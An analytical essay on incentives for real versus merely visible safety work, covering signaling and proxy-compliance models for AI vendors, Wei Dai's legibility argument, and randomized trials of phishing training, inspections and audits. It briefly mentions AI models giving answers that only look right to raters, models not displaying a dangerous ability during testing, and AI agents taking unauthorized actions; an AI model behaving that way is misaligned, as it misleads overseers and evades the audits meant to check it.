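Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work. In their two-worker model, the employer should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest, with strong incentives only for the first. An AI company could set targets for a certification team and pay the engineers who trim permissions a fixed salary. The certification team would resemble the separate audit office that Michael Power criticized, but the separation is useful here because it lets the engineers carry on with work that nobody can measure. This arrangement fails if certification needs the same engineers' time.

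Applying the theory to a whole company takes care, because a customer or regulator can't put a company on a fixed salary. A company facing new requirements can also hire more staff, which may raise its total effort enough to leave the unmeasured work intact. Crowding out should be worst where only a few people understand a system, because the same people must answer the questionnaires and fix the faults.

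### When a visible act informs outsiders

Customers who know that a certificate covers only part of safety may still reward it, because they hope it reflects the parts they can't see. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such an inference is sound, using education as the example. Workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer, who can't tell them apart but can see their education. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, and makes neither group more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

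Less productive workers skip the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must exceed 1. More productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing about their productivity.

Suppose customers will pay an AI supplier $200,000 more if they believe it is careful. A management certificate costs a careful supplier $30,000 and a careless one $50,000, because the careless one has to tidy its records first. Both buy it, so customers can't use it to distinguish them, even though it costs the careless supplier more. A test in which outsiders try to break the product would be more informative. Passing it might cost the careful supplier $80,000 and the careless one $400,000, because the careless one would have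 to repair many faults, so only the careful supplier would pay. A measure is informative only if it costs careful suppliers less than they gain from being believed careful, and costs careless suppliers more than they would gain.

If careful and careless firms gain equally from being believed, a safety measure can distinguish them only if it costs careless firms more. It can cost both the same if careful firms gain more. For example, if customers abandon a supplier after its first serious failure, a careless supplier might collect the higher price for one year and a careful one for ten, so only the careful supplier would find an expensive measure worthwhile. This helps with faults that customers soon notice, but does little for rare catastrophes.

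Spence adds that a signal can be informative about one ability and not another. A certificate might separate orderly companies from disorganized ones while revealing little about whether their models are safe. Even an accurate signal can be wasteful. Suppose a quarter of the workers in the education example are less productive and the threshold is 1.2. Without signaling, everyone would earn the average, 1.75. With it, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep 1.4 after the cost of their education, so everyone is worse off even though the employer can identify each worker correctly. A safety certificate that changes nothing inside companies can still reduce harm if customers use it to switch to safer suppliers, but not if they would have chosen the same supplier anyway.

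AI itself may weaken some of these signals. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models stronger and weaker senders who can pay for AI help in producing a document or other artifact. The artifact separates the two types only if producing it would cost the weaker type at least as much as it would gain by passing for the stronger one. Over some range of quality, the weaker type uses AI while the stronger type, which would save less, still does the work by hand. This narrows the stronger type's cost advantage, and under some conditions both types end up sending the same signal. A polished safety policy used to show that someone at the company had spent a few weeks on the subject. It now shows much less, but a system's resistance to attack is still hard to fake with better writing.

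Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole applied similar reasoning to companies in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010). They traced visibly good behavior to real concern for others, material rewards and a wish to look good. An audience can't easily tell these motives apart from the act alone, so someone who cares about reputation will favor acts that the audience can see. Rewarding or legally requiring an act makes it even less revealing, because people without good motives then do it too. When a law requires every large AI developer to publish a safety framework, publishing one no longer sets a careful developer apart. The law may still be worthwhile because of what the framework makes companies do or lets outsiders check.

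### A vendor that stops at the visible requirement

In a signaling model, careful firms do more than others in order to stand out. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, describe a market in which a vendor has no reason to do so. Their model has an AI vendor, a deployer (the company that buys and uses the AI system) and a regulator. The regulator makes no choices and simply applies fixed rules. The game runs as follows:

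1. The vendor chooses its auditability, t, which is how easy it makes its system to check, and its mitigation, e, which is how much it does to prevent harm.
2. The deployer sees both and decides whether to adopt the system. If it does, it chooses how closely to monitor it, m. By then it has built the system into its work, and leaving would be expensive.
3. Harm either occurs or doesn't. If it does and there is usable evidence, the regulator can penalize the vendor.

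The deployer adopts the system if the system's auditability meets a minimum, such as a certificate or a set of documents that the deployer's purchasing rules require. Meeting this minimum is the visible part of safety in the model, but only mitigation directly lowers the chance of harm.

Burnat and Davidson's worked example sets the floor at 0.2, the chance of harm without mitigation at 0.6, and most other quantities at 1. The main equations are then:

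chance of harm = 0.6 − e

chance of evidence, p = 1 − exp(−t − m)

vendor's payoff = B − t²/2 − e²/2 − (0.6 − e) × (p + Δ)

deployer's payoff = V − I − m²/2 − (0.6 − e) × [1 − p/(1 + s)]

B is what the vendor gains from the sale, V is what the system is worth to the deployer, and I is the cost of installing it. Evidence is more likely when the vendor is easier to audit or the deployer watches more closely. Δ is the added risk of a penalty from independent audits, which the vendor can't restrict. The switching cost, s, measures how locked in the deployer is. The squared terms mean that each further unit of effort costs more than the last.

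Working backward from the deployer's decision gives the solution. Monitoring is useful to the deployer only because evidence helps it recover some of its losses, for example by threatening to leave or demanding compensation. It monitors up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−t − m) / (1 + s)

The deployer monitors less when switching costs are high, because its threat to leave is less credible. It also monitors less when the vendor has already removed most of the risk.

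The vendor anticipates all this. It raises auditability to 0.2 to make the sale and stops there, because anything further would cost money and produce evidence against it. Its mitigation depends on how likely a penalty is:

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + Δ, up to a maximum of 0.6

This is slightly more than the chance of evidence plus Δ. A safer system also attracts less monitoring, which gives the vendor a second reason to reduce harm.

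Burnat and Davidson compare the vendor's choice with the level of mitigation that would be best for society, counting both harm and the cost of preventing it. In the example, this level is 0.6, which removes the risk entirely. They define proxy compliance as auditability exactly at the floor combined with mitigation below the social best. This definition does not require bad faith. It is also broad, since a vendor with auditability at the floor and mitigation of 0.59 would still count. In a chart of their results, they use the label "proxy-dominant" only when mitigation is less than half the social best.

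Solving the equations for three settings gives these results:

| Setting | Switching cost, s | Independent audit, Δ | Monitoring, m | Mitigation, e | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audit rights | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The vendor's auditability is 0.2 in every row. A buyer who checked only whether the vendor met the purchasing rules could not tell a system with a 37% chance of harm from one with none.

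Easier switching cuts expected harm by about 27%. Adding audit rights removes the remaining harm, and audit rights alone would have removed all of it. In this example, Δ has to reach only 0.42 to remove all harm, however locked in the deployer is. Even with high lock-in and a much weaker audit (Δ = 0.2), the same equations give expected harm of about 0.19, which is lower than with easier switching and no audits. The deployer stops monitoring in the last row because no risk remains for it to find.

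Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration, not as estimates for any real market. The zero comes from a convenient assumption that enough effort removes harm completely, which no AI developer can promise. The ranking of the settings is more informative than the figures.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model might seem to imply that documentation is useless, since it doesn't lower the chance of harm directly. But a higher floor makes evidence easier to obtain, and the fear of a penalty then increases mitigation. This is clearest at extreme lock-in, when the deployer stops monitoring altogether. Without independent audits, the vendor's mitigation is then:

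e = 1 − exp(−floor)

Raising the floor from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts mitigation from 0.18 to 0.39 and halves expected harm, from 0.42 to 0.21. After subtracting the vendor's spending on auditability and mitigation, society's net gain is only about 0.05. The vendor also needs to gain about two and a half times as much from the sale to stay in the market, so a high floor could drive some vendors out.

This benefit depends on the documents being usable as evidence. The example assumes that auditability is quite effective at producing such evidence. If it were only a tenth as effective, the same change in the floor would raise mitigation only from 0.02 to 0.05. Test logs that an investigator can compare with a system's behavior are closer to the original assumption, while a statement of ethical principles is closer to the weaker case. A purchasing rule that requires test logs could therefore raise mitigation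 much more than one that requires more pages, which may do little.

The size of the penalty is equally important. In the example it equals the harm done, so a vendor that often escapes detection doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. A penalty of about 3.3 times the harm would lead the vendor to choose full mitigation even at extreme lock-in, without any independent audit. That could work for a chatbot that overcharges customers, but not for a catastrophe, because the damage alone could bankrupt the company.

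Burnat and Davidson consider two other ways to influence the vendor, both of which increase mitigation in the model. Mandatory incident reports can give the regulator evidence that the vendor doesn't control, and liability for harm itself can give the vendor an incentive to mitigate even when audits find nothing. A reporting duty adds little if companies omit incidents or nobody follows up, and existing law provides only part of the liability. The European Union's revised product liability rules cover software and don't require proof of fault, but a claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

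Audit rights also help only if the audits are rigorous. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can become proxy compliance, because the auditor and the company may both benefit from merely appearing rigorous. In their terms, such an audit adds almost nothing to Δ. They don't model how auditors behave, but a field experiment in India found that auditors reported more truthfully when the companies they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

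Proxy compliance in the model results mainly from the assumed purchasing rule. The deployer adopts any system that meets the floor, even though it can see the vendor's mitigation before it buys and will suffer from any harm. A sensible buyer with two vendors would prefer the one that does more, and vendors would then compete on mitigation. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that their model has only one vendor and takes the floor as given. The model probably fits a public agency that buys from a checklist better than a bank that tests rival systems before choosing one.

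*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) starts from nearly opposite assumptions. Only the firms that use a model, not its provider, bear the losses from accidents, such as penalties or damaged reputation. The provider still invests in safety because its customers will pay for a safer model or else do additional safety training themselves. The provider first chooses its safety investment, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms then add their own safety work before competing with one another. This gives the provider a reason to do real safety work even without audits or penalties, as long as customers can tell how safe the model is. If they can't, a provider could charge more for the mere appearance of safety.

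Higher requirements don't always help either. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular field. In the paper's example, a weak safety floor imposed only on the specialist makes the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation. This can happen when the developer leaves more of the safety work to the specialist, who then stops at the legal minimum. Regulating only the developer slightly improves safety in the same example. A floor can't backfire this way in Burnat and Davidson's model, because only the vendor does any mitigation, so their result is most reliable where one company controls most of the risk.

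Burnat and Davidson mention that AI companies' partial compliance with their White House commitments is consistent with the model, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as a lack of staff. The tests they propose are more promising. Researchers could follow vendors before and after an outside body gains the right to test their systems. If the model is right, vendors should then spend more on mitigation, and the gap between the performance they report and the performance others measure should narrow. A simple comparison of industries with and without audits would be misleading, because regulators probably demand audits where the risks are already high.

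### Solving visible problems may speed up release

In all these models, real safety work is good, and the trouble is that companies do too little of it. In November 2025, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argued that some real safety work could increase the risk of catastrophe. Dai used "legible" for safety problems that company leaders and policymakers readily understand, as distinct from measures that outsiders can check. The argument runs roughly as follows:

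1. Leaders understand some safety problems but miss others, which are obscure, difficult or in a common blind spot.
2. They are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a problem they understand appears unsolved.
3. They may well release it despite a problem they don't understand.
4. Solving the problems they understand therefore brings release forward and leaves less time to solve the others.
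5. Researchers and funders tend to miss the same problems as leaders do, so few people work on them.

Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. In Dai's view, making an obscure problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose leaders will release a powerful system once they believe it can't help anyone build a biological weapon. Researchers will get them to that point in ten years, or in eight if more researchers join. Meanwhile, a second problem that leaders don't understand has a 5% chance of being solved each year. The chance that someone solves it before release is 40% over ten years but 34% over eight. The additional researchers help reduce the biological weapons risk, but the system comes out sooner and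 is more likely to have the second problem.

The calculation assumes that leaders wait. Several readers of Dai's argument doubted this, pointing out that AI companies were already releasing models with well-known unsolved problems. In July 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. One reader expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

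If leaders in the example would release the system in year eight whatever its flaws, the argument reverses. The additional researchers no longer bring the date forward, and because of their work the system comes out with one serious problem instead of two. Real companies probably fall between these two cases, since a company may delay a release over one known danger and accept another. The Grok case is weak evidence about how leaders would treat a danger to millions of people, because an offensive chatbot is mostly an embarrassment. To judge whether a particular piece of research speeds up release, one would need to know whether anyone is delaying a product until that research is done.

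Another reader distrusted this kind of argument, which advises against a plainly good improvement because other people will react badly to it. People could use the same reasoning against almost any safety measure, such as better brakes, by arguing that drivers will go faster. Dai replied that many people concerned about AI risk already accept a similar argument against making AI more capable. The reader thought that case was different because capability research directly builds the dangerous thing. The reader's objection justifies asking for good evidence that people will react badly, but it doesn't show that they won't.

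Dai attributed to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano the counterargument that working on legible problems may also help solve illegible ones. Learning to make today's models follow instructions, for example, might give researchers the skills to control much more capable systems later. Dai asked whether there are even less legible problems that would be better to aim for. One reader thought that some popular methods make the illegible problems worse, mainly citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes a model more pleasant to use, but it can also reward answers that only look right to the rater.

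Dai at first gave no examples of illegible problems, which made the argument hard to assess. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a follow-up that month, listed many, including dangers from how people and AI systems interact. Some, such as one about the possibility of influencing universes far larger than our own, are so abstract that a company's board would struggle to know what to do about them.

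A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* questioned whether explaining problems to leaders would help, arguing that markets and governments will adopt only the safety research that suits them. For example, a company could not sell an AI system that refused to put people out of work, however well its managers understood the harm. If so, making a problem legible is much less valuable than solving it. Burnat and Davidson's deployer faces a similar difficulty, since even good evidence of a fault does little for a customer who can't afford to leave.

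## Randomized field experiments on training, inspections and audits

Field experiments can test some of the economic models' predictions about audits and paperwork in real organizations. Researchers have studied cases where chance decided which hospital employees received security training, which workplaces a safety inspector visited, and which factories got an auditor they hadn't chosen. None of the experiments involved AI, but they measured injuries, pollution and clicks on deceptive links, which are much closer to harm than the number of policies a company has.

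### What a lottery rules out

If an inspector visits a factory after a serious accident and injuries fall the following year, they might have fallen without the visit. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, told a US congressional subcommittee that injury rates usually decline soon after a sharp rise. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can mislead in the opposite direction. Inspectors often go where there have been accidents or complaints, so the workplaces they visit tend to have high injury rates that the visits didn't cause.

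Levine also described how a useless program can look effective. The US government's Voluntary Protection Programs accept only workplaces with below-average injury rates. If 100 firms with average rates adopted the programs' methods, and the methods did nothing, some of the firms would still have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those could join. The members would then have fewer injuries than their industry average and fewer than they had before. A certificate for AI companies that required a clean incident record would be misleading in the same way.

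Comparing inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones can produce highly inaccurate results, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014). Assigning inspections by lottery is more reliable because it makes the two groups alike, on average, in management, past accidents and everything else, including things nobody measured. With enough workplaces, a large difference that appears afterward is probably due to the inspections.

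Random assignment doesn't correct inaccurate data, however. In the late 1980s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. Levine's study avoided this problem by using workers' compensation claims instead of company logs.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

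Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords, opening malicious files or visiting malicious websites. Many organizations use embedded training, which sends employees fake phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks. These programs are highly legible because they give a board or regulator a completion rate and a click rate. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organization, that sent fake phishing emails over eight months in 2023.

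The organization randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups. People in the comparison group who clicked on a link saw only an error page. Each of the other four groups got a different lesson: a fixed page of general tips, an interactive question-and-answer exercise, or a version of either one about the email they had just fallen for. Everyone received one fake email a month. The ten emails used different stories, such as a suspended account or a traffic ticket, and the order varied between employees.

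On average, about 14% of the comparison group and 12% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did.

| Fake email | Clicked, comparison group | Clicked, average of the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Account login problem | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
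| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

If a company sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December, clicks could fall by more than 90% even if training had no effect. Without a comparison group, the company could report that drop as a result of training.

Employees received little of the training. Only those who clicked got a lesson, and fewer than 10% clicked in the first month. But 56% clicked at least once over the eight months, so someone who avoided one email could still need training. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate, since employees completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

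All employees also had to take a longer security course every year, which left no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues instead checked whether people who had taken it recently clicked less, and found no significant link. Those who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year. This is weaker evidence than the lottery provides, because a course with a permanent benefit would produce the same pattern. But earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses fades within months, so if the course worked, people who had taken it recently should have clicked less.

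### Why the 19% figure may reflect selection

One result looks much better. Among employees assigned to interactive lessons, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had received one without finishing it. (Odds are the number of people who click divided by the number who don't.)

The 19% figure sounds far larger than 1.7 points partly because it is a relative reduction in odds. If 12% of people would otherwise click, 19% lower odds would reduce that to about 10%, a difference of 2 points. For the vacation email, the rate would fall from 31% to about 27%. The figure also applies only to people who finished an interactive lesson, and employees completed roughly a fifth of those sessions. A 2-point benefit for those who finished would average about 0.4 points across everyone who received such a lesson, so completed lessons probably explain little of the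 overall improvement.

The lessons may not have caused the 19% difference. The lottery determined who was offered an interactive lesson, but employees chose whether to finish it, and those who finished may have been more careful people who would have clicked less anyway. Ho and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. If it were right, people who completed the fixed page should also have done better than those who left it, but they didn't. However, completing the interactive lesson required answering every question, while completing the fixed page only required reaching a button at the bottom, so the interactive lesson was probably a stricter test of diligence.

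Comparing everyone randomly assigned to each group avoids this problem. Averaged over the ten emails, 12.0% of people in the interactive groups clicked, against 12.1% in the fixed-page groups. But so few people finished the training that even a real benefit would barely change these averages. A better experiment would get nearly everyone in a randomly chosen group to finish.

The trial covered only one organization, and it counted clicks, not stolen passwords or breaches. The error page may also have made some people in the comparison group suspicious, which would hide part of the benefit of training.

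### A trial in which training did harm

An earlier experiment found that trained employees did worse. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) worked with a large company that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. A random half saw a training page if they fell for one. This half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with 5.2% (3,087 clicks) for the other half. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times versus 2,155). Lain and colleagues suggest that the training may have given employees a false sense of security about the company's IT, but the experiment can't confirm that.

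The same company also tested warnings placed above suspicious emails, which worked far better. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for a group of about the same size that saw short warnings and 1,289 for one that saw detailed warnings. Warnings therefore reduced clicks by about two-thirds, and the extra detail made no significant difference. The benefit would be smaller in ordinary use, because a filter has to identify an email as suspicious before it can add a warning, whereas the company knew which emails were fake.

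UC San Diego's summary of the hospital trial, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, recommends two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. Both technical measures are sensible, but the trial tested neither.

Different training might work better. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes a 2017 study by Jensen and colleagues in which 7.5% of people responded to a phishing email after mindfulness training, compared with 13.4% after training in rules. A later study by Lain and others, discussed by Ho and colleagues, found that embedded training brought small improvements, but that emails that only warned people of consequences if they failed again worked just as well. The training may therefore help mainly by reminding people about phishing, rather than through what it teaches.

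A company that teaches its staff to use AI safely should not assume that the course reduces risk. It could test this by delaying the course for a random half of the staff and comparing how often each half pastes customer data into a chatbot. Insurers' figures on training are correlations, so they don't establish that training reduces risk.

### Workplace inspections

Inspections have a better record. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and the decline appeared to last at least five years. They found no sign that inspections hurt the firms, but couldn't rule out moderate harm. Their estimate for sales, for example, was compatible with anything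 from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

The study falls short of a fully randomized experiment. According to a U.S. Department of Labor review, the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the lottery but not selected, so they chose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a selected firm. The department rates the evidence as moderate, though it acknowledges that injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections.

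A federal lottery avoided the matching problem and produced a smaller estimate. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Those that OSHA chose by lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years. Only about 80% of them were inspected, which implies that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries. At about $3,400 a visit, OSHA would have spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, not counting the employers' costs. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, because chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect.

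These estimates are probably too low because, within three years, inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which made the two groups more alike. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) puts the benefit at 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organization, describes two randomized studies of targeted inspections, one that found a benefit and one that found no effect. In the second study, firms outside the program were much more likely to have had a recent inspection anyway than in the first. A trial of AI audits would have the same problem if customers were already auditing the comparison companies.

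### Auditors whom the factories didn't choose

Regulators often rely on private auditors, who are usually chosen and paid by the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system produced largely false reports. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit. When independent engineers measured it at the same plants, 59% were over the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

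Working with the state's regulator, the researchers entered 473 plants in a two-year experiment. About half of them kept the old system. For the rest, the experiment made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
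4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the average drop comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

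The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cleanup came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. Plants at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or a power cutoff over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants just over the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behavior in response to accurate reports only where those reports were likely to lead to a serious penalty.

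The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the pay helped, but every auditor in the reformed system got this change at the same time. The researchers also expected the parts to support one another. If only the fee had gone up, an auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing numbers. Two years may also be too short to judge the reform, since auditors and the engineers who checked them could eventually start to collude.

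In a companion experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had an Indian regulator double its inspections of some plants and choose the extra visits at random. By the usual measures of activity, this was a success. They report that the plants were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation. But compliance rose only slightly, which the researchers attribute to poor targeting, since random visits often go to plants that aren't among the worst. They calculate that inspections of plants the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

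### What the training lacked

In the successful inspections and audits, an outsider decided which workplace to inspect or which auditor to send, someone examined the site or repeated the measurement, and a bad result could be expensive. Phishing training at UC San Diego Health had almost none of these features. Employees could close the lesson immediately, nobody checked whether they had learned anything, and the organization had promised that their results wouldn't affect their jobs.

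This comparison is suggestive at best, because no experiment added or removed these features one at a time, and injuries, pollution and clicks are very different outcomes. It also doesn't show that companies should punish employees who click. Ho and colleagues cite recent research in which making training mandatory, or rewarding people for it, did not make it more effective. The email warnings worked without any penalty. They changed the conditions in which people worked, as a network restriction does for an AI agent, and didn't rely on anyone remembering a lesson.

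For AI companies, the Gujarat result is the most useful of these. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire external auditors will be in much the same position as the plants under the old system if they choose and pay those auditors themselves. A public body could instead assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests. Checking the auditors this way would be harder than it was in Gujarat. Pollution auditors and the engineers who checked them used the same standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. If two teams try to break an AI model and only one succeeds, the other may have been less skilled or less lucky. A public body would need standard tests, or models with planted faults, to tell whether an auditor was doing the job.

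### Rare harms and the missing AI trials

These experiments worked because the harms were common, so they can't show how to prevent a rare AI catastrophe. In the federal inspection lottery, serious injuries fell by 4%, or 0.8 per workplace over four years, which implies a baseline of about 20 per workplace. Even with that many injuries at each of 13,251 workplaces, the result was slightly short of statistical significance.

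Knowing what to measure is also harder in an AI audit. Gujarat's auditors looked for a fixed list of pollutants with known limits. An AI auditor may have to look for an ability that nobody has thought to test, or that a model doesn't display during the test. Better incentives can make an auditor report honestly, but they don't help the auditor find a danger that the audit wasn't designed to detect.

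None of these experiments randomly assigned a corporate AI governance measure, such as a release committee, an incident-response plan or a governance platform, and it is unclear whether anyone has run such a trial. A trial would be feasible for common failures. A large company could review the permissions of its AI agents team by team, use a lottery to decide which teams go first, and count unauthorized actions in both groups before reviewing the rest. Every team would still be reviewed, since the lottery would decide only the timing. By the formula for firm-years, about 80 teams in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of teams with an unauthorized action.

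## Insurance claims and the record of security controls, drills and purchased products

Researchers have tested only a few safety measures in randomized trials, but insurers have records on dozens. Cyber insurance covers losses from fraud, data theft and ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. An insurer knows which customers filed claims, and often which security controls they had beforehand, so it can compare losses across thousands of companies. But those companies chose their own controls, and the ones that chose well may have fewer claims for other reasons.

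### How insurers link controls to claims

Insurers learn about a company's security controls mainly through questionnaires and scans of its systems over the internet. Questionnaires can cover anything from passwords to drills, but the answers may be wrong. Scans are more accurate but reveal only what an outsider can reach, such as web and mail servers.

Marsh McLennan owns Marsh, a broker that helps companies buy insurance. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, analysts matched companies' questionnaire answers to a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. They also counted incidents that companies reported but that caused no insured loss. For each control they calculated a ratio, which they call signal strength:

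signal strength = incident rate without the control / incident rate with the control

A ratio of 2 means companies without the control had incidents twice as often as companies with it, and a ratio of 1 means the control made no difference.

| Control | Signal strength | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: software that keeps resetting systems to secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Privileged access: central management of administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% |
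| Advanced security software on laptops and other devices | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Training: fake phishing campaigns at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Multi-factor authentication in three settings at once | 1.44 | Not given |

The ratio for hardening is far above the others, but only 4% of companies lacked the control, so the incident rate without it is based on very few companies. Across all companies, 9.6% had an incident that year, which implies rates of roughly 8% with hardening and 45% without. Marsh McLennan doesn't say how many companies it studied, but in a sample of 1,000, about 18 of the 40 companies without hardening would have had an incident. If five of those 18 had avoided one by chance, the ratio would be about 4. Companies that lacked such a basic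 tool were probably behind on much else too.

The two patching results also look odd. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, and a company that patches high-severity flaws within a week almost certainly patches critical ones at least as fast. Yet the target for critical flaws has the weaker ratio. The most likely explanation is that the companies with the stricter schedule are the best-run quarter, and their other habits also keep incidents down. Both questions were about targets, so neither measured how fast companies actually patched.

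Each ratio covers one control in isolation, and the analysts warn against multiplying the ratios. Companies that have either hardening or managed administrator rights tend to have both, so a company with both is not 16 times safer.

### What 18 studies agree on

A control may rank high in one insurer's data by chance, so it helps to look for results that recur. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Woods and Seymour (2024) reviewed 18 studies that compared security controls with outcomes at real organizations. Eleven of the studies came from industry and seven from universities. They measured different things in different ways, so Woods and Seymour compared how controls ranked within each study instead of averaging the effects.

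Reducing the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach, came first. A company can do this by closing unused network connections, switching off risky services and simplifying its systems. But the attack surface also depends on the company's size. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. An insurer that ignored size would therefore mistake many small companies for careful ones.

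Patching quickly came second. At the insurer Coalition, customers with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. Attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known flaws, so patching everything at top speed would waste effort. Woods and Seymour credit part of patching's success to public databases that help companies decide which flaws to fix first.

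Both of these require ongoing work by technical staff, so a company can't just buy them once. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one. They found little evidence for particular off-the-shelf products and none that would justify requiring specific controls.

The insurer At-Bay reported in *The 2025 InsurSec Report* (2025) that over 90% of its customers said in 2023 that they had offline backups, but only about one in four managed to recover from an incident with them. Another study in the review found that companies with backups paid ransoms about as often as companies without, but companies that could restore their systems paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for the rest. Woods and Seymour point out that this last result is close to a tautology, but it shows that an insurer learns little from a "yes" on a form; it would learn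 much more from a practice restoration.

Insurers may themselves encourage companies to adopt controls without keeping them effective. When At-Bay surveyed security leaders at manufacturing companies in 2024, the most common reason they gave for adopting a control was "The control was required to obtain insurance." At-Bay suspects that such companies don't spend enough to keep the control working. That would match the behavior of Burnat and Davidson's vendor, which stops at the visible requirement, but At-Bay doesn't measure neglect directly.

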